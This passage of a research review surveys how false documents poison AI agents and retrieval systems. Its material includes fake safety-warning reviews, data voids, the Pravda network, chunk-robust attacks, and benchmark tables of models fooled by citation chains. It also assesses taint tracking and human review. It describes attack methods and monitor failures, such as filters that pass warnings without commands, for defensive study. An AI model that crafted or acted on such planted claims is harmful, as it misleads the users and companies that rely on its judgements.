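| Progent | Restricts tool calls with written rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the influence of untrusted data on branches | 0% | 36.5% |

The defences that looked for commands or odd behaviour did almost nothing, because the attack contained no command and the agent kept to its task. CaMeL's normal version performed worse than it should have because a bug dropped the taint label when the quarantined model extracted a value. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

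Random names were far less burdensome and still prevented many attacks. They would not stop the false post in the Tuesday example, because its author doesn't have to impersonate anyone or imitate a data format. Strict tracking depends only on where text came from, so it could restrict that post, but it would restrict an accurate post from the same site just as much.

### Warnings that contain no command

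In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) wrote fake customer reviews that accused tour operators and other travel businesses of endangering people, and recommended a competitor the researchers had invented. The reviews were ordinary false content, and none of them addressed the model. An agent that tries to protect its user would rule out the accused businesses and choose the attacker's.

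The researchers put these reviews among genuine ones and asked the agents for recommendations in ten kinds of travel service. The agents chose the invented company 0.7 per cent of the time without planted reviews, 60.4 per cent with the false safety warnings and 66 per cent with injected commands. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, let through 78 per cent of the warnings but only 16 per cent of the commands. Multiplying success by pass rate gives a combined success rate, with the filter in place, of 47.1 per cent for the warnings and 10.6 per cent for the commands.

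Zendel and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' training to avoid harm. In support of this, fake complaints about unethical conduct succeeded only 8.2 per cent of the time, about as often as simple praise for the attacker's company. But fake reviews comparing the companies on ordinary qualities, such as a guide's knowledge, outperformed the safety warnings on four of the six models. The safety warnings stand out mainly because they also worked on the most cautious model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the attacker's company 22.5 per cent of the time after reading them and 9.3 per cent after reading the comparisons.

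In most of these tests, the attacker had written a quarter of the reviews on the page. But on a longer page, four fake reviews among 120 worked almost as well as 32. The attack also worked on commercial products. Microsoft Edge's assistant chose the attacker's company in all 20 trials, Perplexity's Comet in 60 per cent and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20 per cent. Injected commands succeeded in 20 per cent of trials on Edge and in none on the other two. Both attacks succeeded every time on Brave's assistant.

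Taint tracking might have stopped these agents from booking the attacker's company, but not necessarily from recommending it, and a user who trusts the agent might then make the booking.

### When the product is a judgement

A company could run the Tuesday agent on FIDES. The false post comes from the public web, so FIDES labels it untrusted. The planner queries the quarantined model about whether the library's default settings block the attack, and the model reads the post and returns yes. The strict rule prevents the agent from lowering the repair's priority. The looser rule may allow it because a one-bit answer is too small to carry a command, even though a false yes is all the attacker needs here.

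If the agent only has to report whether the flaw is exploitable, there may be no tool call to refuse. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential, and say that FIDES does not protect against attacks that only change the text of an answer, such as one in AgentDojo that makes the agent recommend a particular place to visit. The untrusted label stays on this text, so the company could display a warning next to it. On Tuesday morning, though, the same warning would appear on almost everything the agent wrote about the flaw.

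A developer could also apply the policy to answers, as Choi and colleagues did when they extended CaMeL for their tests. Costa and colleagues note that limiting answers to trusted sources could greatly reduce an agent's usefulness. The Tuesday agent, for example, could report the vendor's short notice and what it found in the company's own files, but could not use the analyst's test showing that the default settings fail.

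Inaction is harder to control. FIDES checks its policy when the planner issues a tool call. If the agent wrongly classifies the flaw as harmless and moves on to the next one, it issues no call for the policy to block, and the servers stay exposed.

### Holding a decision back

Defenders of this view can reply that the system should limit decisions as well as tool calls. If a decision depends on one unverified claim, the agent should withhold the decision or send it to a person, much as Park and colleagues recommended.

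Zendel and colleagues tested a version of this rule as a single instruction to the agent. It told the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it closely resembled one another. The agent could mention such a claim but needed independent support before ruling out a company. Across three models, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4 to 3.6 per cent. The agents still mentioned the supposed danger in 98.4 per cent of their answers, so they still took in the claim but acted on it differently.

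This rule depends on the model following an instruction, so it doesn't offer the guarantee that a policy check does. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the rule and spread the false claim across more accounts. They also did not measure how much the rule hinders genuine warnings. The first customer to report a real danger is a single source, so the agent would keep recommending the business until someone else reported the danger too.

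The harm from holding back therefore depends on what happens in the meantime. In the Tuesday example, the unverified claim is reassuring. If the agent ignores it, the repair keeps its high priority and, at worst, engineers hurry to fix something that was already safe. In the travel example, the unverified claim is a warning, and ignoring it could get somebody hurt. A company could require stronger evidence for claims that lower the agent's caution than for claims that raise it. An attacker could exploit that too, by reporting false dangers to keep the engineers busy or to drive customers away from a competitor.

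### Sending it to a person

Human review avoids some of these problems but takes time. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent assesses 200 flaws a week and a person needs 20 minutes to check each assessment. Checking them all would take almost 67 hours. If the company reviewed only the 15 cases in which the agent proposed lowering a priority because of a single outside claim, the review would take five hours. The time required depends mostly on how well the system selects cases for review.

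Taint labels alone are a poor way to identify answers that depend on unverified text, because an answer inherits the labels of everything the model read beforehand. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which parts of the context influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from only those parts. A company could use such a method to find decisions that depend on a single post, though it would require extra model calls.

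Reviewers also need better information than current products tend to give them. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval lead to "confirmation fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Choi and colleagues found that Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which button it meant. The coding agents asked before running a command, but justified it with reasoning based on the forged data, so the request looked sensible. The researchers expect users to approve such requests, though they infer this from the messages and report no user study.

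Automatic checks can also mislead reviewers. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 forged-data attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one. In the other 13 cases, a reviewer who investigated the stated reason would have found no problem and might have approved the action.

A useful request would include the claim, a link to its source and what the agent would do differently if the claim were false. But a reviewer who only reads the false post can judge it little better than the agent can. An engineer, however, can install the library with its default settings on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works. If nobody has time to do that on Tuesday, the repair should keep its original priority.

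## The view that poisoning works mainly where evidence is scarce

The more often false documents would succeed outside a laboratory, the more engineers' time a company should spend checking its agents' decisions. Several researchers have given reasons to think they would succeed less often than one would expect from the best-known figures. These researchers don't form a school, and some build attacks themselves. Their work supports three claims: false documents fail where good ones are plentiful, laboratory attacks rely on favourable conditions, and much of what looks like manipulation is caused by missing information. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the others.

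Earlier experiments support the claim about plentiful documents. Park and colleagues' agent adopted none of the false claims about well-documented flaws. The success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack fell by more than half on one question set when the model read 50 texts instead of five.

### Data voids

The idea that missing information creates an opening for manipulators comes from research on search engines. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) define a data void as a search for which there is little or no relevant material, or only very bad material. Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. A search for the name seemed to return tens of thousands of results, but most of the first page was entries that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place and did some basic search optimisation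 could probably have reached the first page. Fewer than 3 per cent of Bing searches led users beyond the first page of results.

Breaking news creates voids too. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Manipulators knew that little good material about the town existed, so they used Twitter and Reddit to link it and the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results and the suggested queries, and Newsweek had put the claim in a headline. Fact-checkers later filled the void, but most people had searched in the first days.

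boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024) that search engines at the time never told people there was too little information. They were designed to return something. The top-k retrievers that agents use have the same weakness, because they return the five best-matching texts even if all five are poor.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Partly for this reason, the American Sunlight Project suspects that the intended audience is AI models, and it calls the tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers getting falsehoods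 into both training data and the search results that chatbots read, but only the search results are part of the inference-time supply chain.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 15 claims with three prompts each. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, one assumed it was true, and one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles directly. Some of these articles were only weeks old, so the chatbots that cited them had almost certainly found them by searching.

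Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in four separate runs each from Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard. Three covered broad claims that the press had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five covered details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

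| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Prompts that assumed or promoted the claim | Two-thirds | None |
| Responses that repeated or supported the claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Responses that linked to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| Repetition with a caution attached | Counted as misinformation | Counted only if the chatbot confirmed the claim |

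The two teams differ far more on how often chatbots endorsed the claims than on how often Pravda pages reached the chatbots. Differences in how they worded the questions and scored the answers explain much of this. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no links to Pravda in the responses. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts and that it counted claims as repeated even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts as a reflection of how some people use chatbots. That is a fair reason to include them,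 but it makes the combined rate a poor measure of what happens when someone asks a neutral question.

Framing can't explain every difference. NewsGuard also asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four chatbots said they had, citing Pravda. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest in November in which ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed this claim and the one about Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard says repeat tests give different results partly because debunks appear in the meantime. That would also support the view that false claims work best before anyone has answered them. NewsGuard adds that its audits test claims in the month they spread, but this can't be true of the whole Pravda audit, which drew on claims going back to April 2022.

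Alyukov and colleagues found that the three broad questions never produced a link to Pravda. Of the 34 responses that linked to it, 14 answered NewsGuard's questions and 20 answered the questions about obscure details. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda where better sources are missing, and argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

That argument is stronger against claims of corrupted training data than against claims of manipulated search results. A network that publishes on every subject will tend to reach the top results only where it has little competition, so deliberate flooding and data voids would produce much the same pattern. Ridl similarly says that the data-void findings do not contradict NewsGuard's, and Lawfare describes propagandists exploiting such voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target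 voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their doubt concerns the network's intentions, which don't change the answer the user gets.

The chatbots also differed widely, which the averages in the reply don't show. Grok linked to Pravda six times, ChatGPT and Gemini never did, and Copilot gave the other 28 links, in 27 per cent of its responses. But Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, and only four of the 21 used Pravda links as support. Data voids may therefore explain the Pravda links but not most of the false answers, some of which the models may have made up. The researchers, who call the study preliminary, could not rule this out, but they note that several chatbots made the same mistakes and that none invented web addresses.

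Later NewsGuard audits covered false news claims in general. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) gives a false information rate of 35 per cent for August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, and links the rise to chatbots' adoption of live web search. According to The Decoder, the August 2025 rates ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 56.67 per cent for Inflection's model. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. The tests were small, with ten claims and three prompts per claim (Euronews, 2025).

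The year-on-year comparison is less reliable than it looks, because results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts July's rate of false claims at 20 per cent, a month before the 35 per cent figure. The fail rate, which also counts non-responses, fell from 40 per cent in June to 25 per cent in July. NewsGuard (2025) attributed June's high rate partly to false claims that spread before accurate reporting was available. NewsGuard and its critics therefore agree that missing information matters, and disagree mainly about how much to blame the people who exploit it.

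### Attacks on realistic systems

Another reason for doubt is that early experiments often left out steps that ordinary RAG systems perform. Most systems divide documents into short passages, called chunks, and search those. If a *PoisonedRAG* text is split in the middle, one chunk may resemble the question while the other contains the falsehood, so neither is likely to be both retrieved and misleading. Users also rarely word a question exactly as an attacker expects.

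*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier attacks, including *PoisonedRAG*, on a system with these features. The system used chunks of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the model the three best matches. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the most successful earlier attack produced the attacker's answer 54 per cent of the time with Llama 3, an open-weight model. Rewording the questions cut the earlier attacks' success by a further 40 to 50 per cent.

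Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a poisoned document's relevance survives the division into chunks. For a query q and a document D divided into chunks c, they define the signal retention rate as

SRR = max s(q, c) / s(q, D)

where s is the retriever's similarity score and the maximum is taken over all the chunks. If the whole document scores 0.80 and its best chunk scores 0.24, the rate is 0.30. With the smallest chunks, the median for *PoisonedRAG* was 0.319, and two other attacks had similar medians. A chunk needed a rate of about 0.70 to reliably get past the reranker, a second model that compares each retrieved chunk closely with the query and keeps the best. Every document from the three earlier attacks fell below that level.

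Both teams then built attacks that overcame these obstacles. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to write short false passages that still work after being split into chunks or when a user rewords the question. Their attack succeeded on 88 per cent of the Harry Potter questions, and rewording lowered that rate by only 7 per cent. It succeeded 86 to 92 per cent of the time when other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers. Nie and colleagues' attack had a median retention rate of 0.807 with the smallest chunks.

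Defences modestly reduced *Confundo*'s success rate, to 78 per cent with a reranker and to 73 per cent when the system reworded both the question and the retrieved text. The reranker probably did little because it seems to have only reordered the retrieved chunks, whereas the one in Nie and colleagues' system also discarded some.

The sceptics are therefore right that the early success rates overstate what those attacks would achieve in practice. But attackers who know about the technical obstacles can work around them. They may not even need to, since Hu and colleagues note that the earlier attacks still work when a document is too short to be divided.

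Neither paper shows how easily an attacker can get a document into the corpus, because both assume that it is already there. *Confundo* also doesn't clearly refute the claim about plentiful evidence, although it includes a question about the Harry Potter series, which has been written about extensively. The question is which house has the ball at a particular moment in a match. The answer probably depends on a single passage, so the evidence on that point is scarce.

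The January 2026 paper on health-record agents that TechRadar cites raises a similar doubt about MINJA, the attack on shared memory banks, which weakened as genuine patient queries accumulated. But MINJA held up on other data, so having many genuine records is not a reliable defence.

### Where agents need to look things up

Alyukov and colleagues reassure chatbot users that poisoning succeeds only under three conditions: the user asks a very specific question, the subject is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. The Tuesday agent routinely meets the first two, because its job is to ask specific questions about flaws that nobody has had time to write about.

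An agent also has more reason to search when its model can't already answer the question, so its searches tend to over-represent thinly covered subjects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 950 of 1,000 questions concern well-covered subjects and 50 concern thinly covered ones. If the agent looks up one in ten of the first group and nine in ten of the second, it makes 95 searches on well-covered subjects and 45 on thinly covered ones. Thinly covered subjects then account for 5 per cent of the questions but 32 per cent of the searches. The real proportions are uncertain. Alyukov and colleagues say there is little evidence about how people use chatbots, and suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data. Similar data on agents' searches would help considerably in judging how reassuring the sceptical case is.

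Interest in a new flaw also peaks when the available information is least reliable, as happened with Sutherland Springs. By the time good analyses have made the false post harmless, the company may already have decided which servers to repair. Similarly, developers most need documentation for a new library when few people have used it.

Small languages are another likely weak spot, but the evidence is thinner. Park and colleagues chose their Korean exercises because these had few English write-ups to compete with a false one. The Pravda network publishes in Irish and Finnish, among other languages, but Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so they did not test small languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. These are large languages, so a shortage of text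 cannot be the whole explanation, though even a language with plenty of text can have little reliable reporting on a particular claim.

Attackers can also create scarcity. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who invent a new term, publish material about it and then encourage people to search for it. Adding detail to an old falsehood has much the same effect. Journalists have widely debunked the general story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but they are unlikely to have checked every invented number and location. Whoever wrote the false post about a library could similarly avoid the existing articles by making a claim about one setting in one version.

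If scarcity is the problem, deleting bad documents will not solve it. Golebiewski and boyd argue that new malicious material easily replaces whatever a search company removes, so somebody has to publish good material instead. In the Tuesday example, the vendor could test its default settings and publish the result with the first notice, which would give the agent a competing document. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines show warnings for queries that lead to a data void and pass those warnings on to chatbots. An agent could respond to such a warning by keeping the repair's priority unchanged. To detect a data void, however, the search engine would need a better measure than the number of results, because Harrold-Oklaunion had tens of thousands.

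## Whether better models outgrow the weakness

If better models stopped accepting the falsehoods in data voids, there would be less need to spend time and money filling those voids. Views differ on whether this will happen. Park and colleagues expect progress on some claims and little on others. Wilson assumes that attackers will sometimes fool AI systems, and designs such as FIDES give up a good deal of usefulness because they make the same assumption. If models are outgrowing the weakness, companies are giving up that usefulness for protection they will soon not need.

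A newer model might know more, judge sources better, or be more likely to test a claim with its tools. More knowledge would help the Tuesday agent only if the training data covered the library's default settings. Better judgement might make the agent wary of an unknown author, but would not show whether the defaults block the attack. The agent could find that out with a test if it had a copy of the library and permission to run it.

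### More knowledge

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how a model's knowledge protects it from recommending a product that does not exist. They collected ten real search results for each of 225 products and replaced the leading brand's name in some pages with an invented one. Twelve models then read the pages and made recommendations. In tests of six open-weight models on digital products, when only the top page was false, up to 27 per cent of a model's answers recommended the invented product. The same page in any lower position had almost no effect. When the top three pages were altered, the rates for all twelve models ranged from 13.3 to 73.8 per cent.

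The models did best on products they knew. With three altered pages, they recommended the fake in 22.8 per cent of answers about phones and computers and 81.7 per cent of answers about restaurants. Luo and Chen also asked models to name brands without search results. The more the models agreed on the real brands in a category, the less often the fake succeeded there (correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories). This fits the Verification Boundary, since a model that reliably knows the real brands can check the false page against that knowledge.

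But a model's memory is a poor test of whether something new is real. It cannot show whether an unfamiliar restaurant is new, obscure or invented. Luo and Chen tried a filter that accepted a brand only if the model could have named it without searching. The filter removed 95 per cent of the fakes, but also 62 to 79 per cent of the legitimate recommendations.

A model that answers correctly on its own can also be misled by a document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models with accounts of official guidance that had since changed. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly. After reading one outdated document, it abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. Among the open models, size brought no consistent benefit. Telling models to follow the document raised the share of answers they abandoned from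 30 to 66 per cent for Llama and from 37 to 75 per cent for Qwen.

Results across OpenAI's models show no steady improvement. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) added one false text to a corpus and asked questions the system had answered correctly without it. The table averages the results over three question sets. The last column covers four attacks that rely on false statements, including CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as an update to older sources.

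| Model | CorruptRAG | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 49% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.2 overall but was still far more vulnerable than GPT-4o to a false update. This may be partly because developers want models to accept real updates. The scoring may also be unfair to newer models, because it counted a model as fooled whenever its response contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned that answer only to reject it.

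### Better judgement of sources

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recommend what an attacker's pages promote. They gave 13 models 44 tasks about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as choosing a password manager. A proxy inserted false material into real search results, and the agents could search again before answering. Another model judged whether the final answer endorsed the attacker's product or service.

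The researchers used six kinds of false material. Two were hidden in a page's code, one as a command to the agent and the other as a factual claim. Another appeared only in the summary under a search result. The others were a page from an apparent authority, three apparently independent sources that agreed, and a chain in which a review cited an authority and a forum post cited both. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model endorsed the target, with the most vulnerable models first. One task equals 2.3 percentage points in every column except the last.

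| Model | Citation chain | Three sources | False authority | Hidden claim | False summary | Hidden command | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.9 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.0 | 45.5 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | 52.3 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4 | 34.1 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
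| MiniMax M2.7 | 45.5 | 29.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 40.9 | 29.5 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.5 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
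| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 37.2 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 13.4 |

Among models from the same developer, the stronger one generally did better. Sonnet beat Haiku, and DeepSeek's Pro model beat its Flash model. Differences between developers were larger, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the small GPT-5.4-nano. Newer versions did not improve on everything. Gemini 3.5 Flash endorsed fewer targets overall than Gemini 3 Flash but more of those backed by a citation chain.

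The two best models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed good source judgement: it noted that some results might be coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per task on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it already knew. Prior knowledge would work well for password managers, since many of them are well established.

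A smaller test supports this explanation. The researchers asked models for help with tasks that needed an agent skill, and planted three sources recommending a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 in 16. Sonnet never accepted it. However, in eight of ten cases with no planted material, Sonnet denied that OpenClaw, a real agent framework, or its skills were a legitimate option. It made no such mistake in a few tests of other tools. Some of its resistance may therefore come from general suspicion, which also leads it to reject true claims.

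Sonnet also did far worse in Luo and Chen's experiment. Four models appear in both studies, and their order is almost exactly reversed.

| Model | Fooled in Luo and Chen's test | Fooled in Chen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

The type of false page may explain part of this. Luo and Chen mostly changed a brand name in an otherwise genuine page, whereas Chen and colleagues wrote their false material from scratch. When Luo and Chen tried entirely invented reviews, eleven models did worse but Sonnet did better, so Sonnet may be better at spotting invented pages than altered ones. The models Luo and Chen tested also could not search for more evidence. Language is a less likely cause, because most models' rates changed little when the researchers repeated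 part of the Chinese test in English. Neither ranking is a general measure of how well a model resists false facts.

Models can also add to a falsehood. On one query in Luo and Chen's test, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended the fake product and invented praise for it from online communities. Asking the same model to check its answer may not catch such errors. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers on consumer technology. The models rated answers that endorsed the attacker's target 0.61 out of 1 on average, whereas an outside model rated them 0.30.

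Clear labels help stronger models judge a document. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same guidance with either a date when it was valid or a date when it was not. The dates alone changed few answers. Once the researchers stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases, while smaller models improved less. The author of a false post will not add an honest label, so someone else would have to.

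### Readiness to check

When a claim looks doubtful, a model can search for more evidence. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked whether agents do this. They gave ten models 120 shopping questions and a private collection of 72,039 real pages, and added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The agents could search the collection and choose which pages to open. In the simplest version, the false pages only made claims about the brands. In the most elaborate, they added apparent ratings, certificates and reports. The table shows how often agents recommended an invented brand after seeing it, with ordinary instructions and with a warning to be cautious.

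| Model | Simple, ordinary | Simple, cautioned | Elaborate, ordinary | Elaborate, cautioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 17.2% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 25.0% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 26.6% | 64.5% | 48.1% |

The two Qwen models provide some evidence that newer generations improve. Qwen3.8-27B did better than the older Qwen3.5 model in all four conditions, despite having about one-fifteenth as many parameters. Even so, the best rate in the table is about one in nine.

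Agents with ordinary instructions seldom checked the brand. They searched for independent evidence about it and then opened a new, genuine page in only about 2 per cent of runs. The warning raised this to 17 per cent. Of 23 runs with the warning in which an agent first accepted the brand and then checked it, 17 ended without a recommendation. The sample is small, but it suggests that the main problem was a failure to check, and that agents could often have corrected themselves if they had checked.

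GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why warnings and actions need separate scores. With the cautious instructions, its average score for recognising unreliable evidence rose from 1.09 to 1.55 out of 2, but it recommended the invented brands about as often as before. These averages don't show how many answers contained both a warning and a recommendation. The Context Hub audit found cases where Sonnet flagged the fake package and added it anyway.

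More reasoning lowered attack success rates against Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B by 9 to 20 percentage points in Bi and colleagues' test, but raised them by 9 and 18 points against two smaller models in Luo and Chen's. Cautious instructions also helped in Bi and colleagues' test, but in Luo and Chen's they raised the rates against six commercial models by an average of 24 points. One likely reason is that only Bi and colleagues' agents could search for more evidence when in doubt. Luo and Chen's instructions also told the models to look for agreement between sources, which may have favored the fake because it appeared in three of the ten pages.

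In both tests that allowed searching, an agent could check a claim only by reading more text, some of it also false. None of the agents could run code, inspect a version or examine a product. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues came closest to allowing such checks when they gave models a tool for searching source code, and the models became much less likely to accept a false entry. A better model could get more out of such tools by choosing more informative checks or noticing unexpected results. But even a very good model could not use them to find out whether a restaurant's customers fell ill last month.

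### Commands and false facts

Developers often publish prompt injection tests, and the newest models do very well on them. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes such tests in its assessment of agent safety. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes one benchmark in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 20 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 worked across 129 scenarios.

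These figures measure resistance to commands, which matches how Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* defines prompt injection. A model could score perfectly on such a test and still treat the false post about the library as true.

Opus 4.8 resisted injected commands better than false facts. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, a single injected command succeeded against it 0.5 per cent of the time. In Bi and colleagues' test, with ordinary instructions, it recommended between 30 and 52 per cent of the invented brands it saw. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but Chen and colleagues found a similar gap within one experiment, where hidden commands succeeded in 0.3 per cent of cases and citation chains in 37.2 per cent. None of these studies of false facts included Opus 5, so we can infer little from its progress on commands about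 how it would treat the Tuesday post.

Progress on commands is also uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5's 20.8 per cent in the 15-attempt test. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested one attack written in the style of an instruction, which succeeded on 91 to 99 per cent of questions with GPT-5.2 and still on more than half with GPT-5.5.

Resistance to commands is easier to train and score than resistance to false facts. An agent should almost never obey a stranger's instruction on a web page, so a developer can treat obedience as a failure without knowing whether anything else on the page is true. A test of false facts needs reliable answers. It also needs true documents that surprise the model, because otherwise a developer could raise the score by training the model to reject everything new.

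### An experiment that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same false documents to each new generation of models, with and without a way to check them. Park and colleagues did part of this and found that Opus 4.6 rejected some of the claims Opus 4 had adopted, but they compared only these two generations and gave neither model a special way to check the documents.

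In a fuller version, researchers would write false claims about software and pair each with a true document of similar length and style. Before any model read the claims, they would sort them by whether local files, common knowledge or a test could refute them. Each model would then do the same tasks under two conditions. In one, it could only read and search. In the other, it could also inspect settings and run code on an isolated machine with the exact version of the software.

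A fixed set of claims would get easier over time, since a flaw that is new to one model may be well known to the next. So the researchers would need a second set for each generation of models, about matters that arose after its training ended. They would also need to keep the fixed set private so that developers did not train on it. Comparing the sets would help separate the three kinds of improvement.

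| Result in newer models | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They adopt fewer false claims from the fixed set, but not from the new one | They know more |
| They adopt fewer new false claims without means of checking, and still accept the true ones | They judge sources better |
| They adopt fewer new false claims only when they can run tests | They use tools better |
| They reject more true and false claims alike | They have become more suspicious |

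To test whether better models outgrow the weakness, researchers would have to keep the software around the model the same. Chen and colleagues found that moving Gemini 3 Flash into OpenClaw's standard set-up raised the success rate of false authorities by 31.8 percentage points, while the same change lowered it for two other models. Researchers should also score warnings and actions separately, and repeat each task without any planted document to see how often the model fails anyway.

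About 100 claims per condition would usually be enough for the experiment to detect a fall in adoption from 60 to 40 per cent, though smaller changes would need many more. Researchers should tell the agent to test the claim in some runs and only make the tools available in others. If an agent succeeds only when told to test, it can check claims but isn't inclined to do so unprompted, and the company deploying it would have to require the check.

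## Whether a document's origin, or agreement among sources, shows that it is true

Many claims will never get such a check, because the agent has no copy of the software or nobody has time to set up a test. A company then has to judge a document by indirect signs. Supply-chain controls rely on its origin, and multi-source checks rely on its agreement with other documents.

A valid signature shows who published a text and that nobody has changed it, but a vendor can sign a mistake, and a true statement can become false after the vendor signs it. In August 2026, researchers used only genuine documentation to show how both problems can affect coding agents.

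### Genuine files with unclaimed names

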